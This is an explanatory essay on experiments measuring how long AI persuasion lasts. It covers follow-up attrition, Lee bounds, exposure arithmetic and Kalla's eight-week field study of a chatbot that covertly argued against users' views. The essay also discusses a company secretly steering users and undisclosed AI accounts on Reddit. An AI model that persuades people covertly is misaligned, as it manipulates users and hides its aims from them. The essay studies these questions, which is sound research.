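A single follow-up can't show how an effect declines over time. If an effect of 10 points has fallen to 4 after a month, it may still be falling towards zero or it may have levelled off. Asking the same people after one month and again after three would help, but some would remember their one-month answer and repeat it. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning half the participants to each date, though this leaves a smaller sample at each.

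Events between the two surveys can also change opinions. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-written articles and chatbot conversations could protect American voters against false claims about elections. Their first survey ended on 4 November 2024 and the second began on 11 November, so the presidential election fell between them. The control group lived through the same election, so the researchers can subtract its average effect on beliefs. But the election might also have made the articles more or less convincing, and a control group can't correct for that.

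An effect can shrink when readers go back to their old opinion, but also when the control group's opinion changes. Suppose support for a meat-free day falls from 60 to 58 among people who read the health argument and rises from 50 to 54 in the control group. The effect drops by 6 points, from 10 to 4, but only 2 of those points come from readers changing their minds back. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) makes a similar point about an experiment on correcting misconceptions. Researchers should report each group's average as well as the difference.

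If an AI used invented facts, the researchers have to correct them before participants leave. A follow-up survey then measures how much of the persuasion remains after the correction.

### People who don't come back

Of the 5,432 people in Linegar and colleagues' first survey, 4,385 (81%) answered the second. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues re-contacted the roughly 4,055 people who had discussed British policies with an AI or a human persuader five to ten months earlier, and 2,782 (69%) answered.

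People who return for the follow-up may have reacted differently from those who don't. Suppose the health argument raises support by 10 points among all participants, but by 12 among those who later return. If the effect among returners is 6 points at the follow-up, comparing 6 with 10 suggests that 60% of it lasted, when only half did (6 of the original 12 points). Researchers should calculate both effects for the same people, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

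A worse problem is that more people may return for a follow-up from one group than from another, as can also happen when people quit partway through an experiment. In the misconceptions experiment, 375 people discussed their misconception with an AI, read a textbook correction or had a neutral AI conversation. After ten days, between 93% and 98% of each group returned, with no reliable difference between groups. After two months, 88% of the misconception discussion group, 92% of the textbook group and 80% of the neutral conversation group returned, differences that chance would rarely produce.

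Researchers can check how different the missing people would have to be to change the result. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* includes an analysis that assumes the missing people from the neutral group believed the misconception 20 or 30 points more strongly than the statistical model predicted. With a fifth of the group missing, this assumption raises the group's average by 4 or 6 points (0.20 × 20 or 0.20 × 30), which is larger than many of the effects researchers are looking for.

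*Lee bounds* give a range for the effect without requiring a guess about what the missing people think. Suppose 180 of the 200 people who read the health argument return, but only 160 of the 200 in the control group do. The argument may have kept 20 extra people in the study. The researcher recalculates the effect twice, first without the 20 returning readers with the highest support, then without the 20 with the lowest. If the measured effect is 6 points and opinions have a standard deviation of 25, the bounds are about 0.7 and 11.3 points. A difference of ten percentage points in return rates leaves the size of the effect very uncertain, even before allowing for random error. The method assumes that the argument never made anyone less likely to return.

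Hackenburg and colleagues found no difference in return rates between people who had talked with an AI and those who had talked with a human. The AI's lead also remained when they calculated bounds like these, and when they gave more weight to returners who resembled the people who did not return.

### What remains after one to ten months

In their earlier experiments on British political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues re-contacted people a month after they had talked with GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. The table compares this with the September 2026 re-contact.

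| Persuader | Time since the conversation | Effect at the time | Effect at follow-up | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 month | about 9 points | 3 to 4 points | 36–42% |
| Newer AI models | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

The decline seems to slow. If 39% of the effect survived each month, 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.1 after five months, but the newer models' effect was still 1.9 points (95% interval from 0.4 to 3.3). Perhaps most of the effect fades within weeks and a small part lasts much longer, although the two follow-ups involved different models and participants.

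The AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the human persuaders, down from 5.6 points at the time. This remaining lead may be due to the AI's larger initial effect, so it doesn't show that the AI's arguments lasted better. If people had also kept 14% of the human persuaders' effect, 1.0 point would have remained, well within the margin of error for the 0.4 points the researchers found.

Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that their effect had not diminished after two months. Someone who learns that a particular claim is false may have less reason to return to their earlier view than someone who has heard one side of a policy debate. Some caution is needed because Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on AI persuasion, mentions that a flaw was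 later found in the analysis of the team's conspiracy research.

The advantage in donations did not last. About four and a half months after the Save the Children experiment, participants got a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it away. Those who had talked with the AI gave 1.4p more than those who had talked with a canvasser (95% interval −2.2p to 5.0p), compared with 14.7p more in the original experiment. Neither group gave detectably more than the control group. Lasting effects matter less for donations than for opinions, because the charity keeps the money it has already received, while a change of opinion has to last until people act on it.

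### What a lasting effect says about honesty

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as demand effects or careless answers. A participant who reported more support for a policy to please a friendly chatbot has little reason to do so again ten months later, when she may not remember which side the chatbot took.

The argument applies only to the part of the effect that lasted. Of the AI's original 12.9-point effect, 11 points had gone by the follow-up. Those 11 points could have been real changes of opinion that wore off, or politeness that ended with the conversation, and the follow-up can't distinguish the two. People could also remember their second answer and repeat it to be consistent, though this is much more plausible after a week than after ten months. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, and the lower end of the interval for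 the AI's remaining effect is close to zero, so the follow-up would be worth repeating with a preregistered plan.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

Follow-ups measure how long an effect lasts after a conversation that researchers arranged. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The preregistered field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three conditions.

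| Condition | Effect on attitudes | Equivalent on a yes/no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that secretly argued against the person's view of an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally | 0.034 SD | 1pp |
| An unmodified chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 SD | 21pp |
| An unmodified chatbot only | – | – |

One open conversation had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation.

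The covert effect may be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. The margin of error would then be about 0.09 standard deviations if attitudes were measured only afterwards, or about 0.05 if they were also measured beforehand and the two measurements correlated at 0.8. Even at the top of the range given by the larger margin, about 0.12, the covert effect would be a third of the open one.

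The comparison with the unmodified chatbot gives a clear estimate of what access to a covertly persuasive chatbot does over eight weeks. The gap between the covert and open conditions is harder to explain, because they differed in several ways at once:

- **Exposure.** Everyone who had the open conversation discussed the policy. People with the covert chatbot discussed it only if it came up.
- **Covertness.** A chatbot that hides its aim may have to argue more gently, and its user may pay less attention.
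- **Timing.** The open conversation came after the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade than an argument the covert chatbot made in week two.
- **Demand effects.** The aim of the open conversation was easier to guess.

The covert arguments could have had a smaller average effect than the open conversation simply because few users raised the policy. If one user in ten did, an average effect of 0.034 across all users would mean an effect of 0.34 among those who raised it, almost as large as that of the open conversation. Covert persuasion would then work, but few users would encounter it. If every user raised the policy, the covert arguments were far weaker than the open one and hardly worked at all.

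Chat logs can help to tell these cases apart. Researchers can compare people who mentioned the policy to the covert chatbot with people who mentioned it to the unmodified one. The two chatbots behave identically until someone first mentions the policy, so random assignment still makes these groups comparable. Comparing covert-chatbot users who mentioned the policy with those who didn't would be misleading, because people who talk about economic policy differ from people who don't.

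*Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment on conversations about conspiracy theories in which telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably change its effect. Belief fell by 9.1 points, about 1.8 points less than in the ordinary version, with an interval from 6.1 points less to 2.5 points more. If disclosing the aim makes so little difference, secrecy alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. But every participant in that experiment discussed the conspiracy theory at length, and users of Kalla's covert chatbot may not have discussed the policy as much.

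A researcher could separate the effects of exposure and covertness by randomising both. Some users would have a chatbot that brings up the policy once a week, while others would have one that discusses it only when the topic arises. Half of each group would be told that the chatbot aims to persuade them. Measuring everyone's attitudes a month after the last conversation would make the time for effects to fade more equal.

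### Exposure times effect

The total influence of a message depends on how many people it reaches as well as how much it changes each of them:

$$\text{average change} = \text{share reached} \times \text{effect on each person reached} \times \text{share of the effect left}$$

Suppose a charity wants the 10,000 employees of a company to support a meat-free day. It invites them all to chat with an AI, and 2% accept. The chat raises those employees' support by 10 points, so average support across all employees rises by 0.2 points (0.02 × 10). A poster raises its readers' support by only 1 point, but 60% of employees read it, so the average rises by 0.6 points. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would raise the average by 0.4 points, still less than the poster, while getting 10% of employees to chat would raise it by 1 point. If employees vote on the meat-free day months later, when only 14%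 of the chatbot's effect remains, the original 0.2-point rise will have shrunk to 0.03.

The formula requires the effect on people reached outside the study, which may differ from the effect on paid participants. For example, employees who accept an invitation to discuss meat-free days may already support them, leaving little room for their support to increase.

Ben Tappin, who worked on several of the British experiments, argues that researchers have concentrated on how persuasive messages are, although how many people see them matters more. According to *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as other content, while persuasiveness varies much less. The experiments in this field also found much smaller differences in persuasiveness. The AI was about one and a half times as persuasive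 as elite debaters, and the best instructions made AI about a quarter more persuasive on political issues. Improvements of that size matter little if one campaign reaches a hundred times as many people as another.

Few people seem keen to talk politics with an AI. Huxiu, citing a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to do so. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes an American campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied to texts from an AI chatbot. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters targeted.

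The cost of getting people's attention also limits how much money AI saves. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with ordinary campaign methods, including the cost of reaching people. That saving is useful, but much smaller than the difference in hourly cost between a canvasser and a chatbot.

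### Whether missing influence discredits the experiments

Tadepalli argues that AI can't be as persuasive as experiments suggest, because we would see its influence in the world and we don't. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. If the AI messages had caused a late swing towards the Republicans, the polls would have underestimated the Republicans instead.

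Foreign propaganda has not done much better. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far campaigns spread, and many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion unusually easy, because participants volunteer their attention, treat the AI as a trustworthy source and probably don't hold their opinions very strongly.

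The election results are weak evidence about conversations because they involve advertisements made with AI, while most of the large effects in experiments come from chats that last several minutes. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, so a larger swing towards the Democrats could have hidden a small one towards the Republicans. The texting campaign is a closer match, although CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns using such texts to hear from voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

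If 1.7% of targeted voters reply and each moves by 10 points, the average across all targeted voters rises by 0.17 points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, that is an effect of 0.007 standard deviations, which is too small for any poll to detect. An experiment would need about 340,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. We should therefore expect no visible influence when few people take part, and its absence can't show that the experiments overestimate the effect on those who do.

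Some participants do have strong opinions. Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during real election campaigns. According to PsyPost, a conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100, and it affected committed partisans too. This is less than half the average effect in the British experiments on policy issues, so Tadepalli may be right that firmer opinions are harder to move.

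A stronger reply is that exposure could grow. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people already talk with chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so an AI company could reach people without texting strangers. Huxiu's commentary warns that if people come to use AI for search, shopping and news, even a small effect per conversation could give the AI's owner great power. It adds that earlier fears about new media were often exaggerated.

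Kalla's covert chatbot is the closest test of that possibility. Its effect of 1 percentage point is small for one person but could matter in a close election, though the estimate is small enough that the true effect could be zero. The chatbot argued against whatever each user believed, whereas a company pushing one side could convert mainly opponents. If half its users were opponents, support would rise by about half a point. The company would also have to keep this up for weeks without anyone noticing.

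More field experiments would help, but covert ones raise serious ethical problems. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) studied AI persuasion on Reddit, where undisclosed AI accounts debated users of r/ChangeMyView, a forum for people who want their opinions challenged. According to *How Far Did They Go?*, the experiment ended after an ethical backlash. A campaign can instead run an open test by randomly choosing which voters on its list to invite to chat with an AI, then surveying people from both groups. If the survey includes invited people who didn't chat, the difference between the groups reflects them too.
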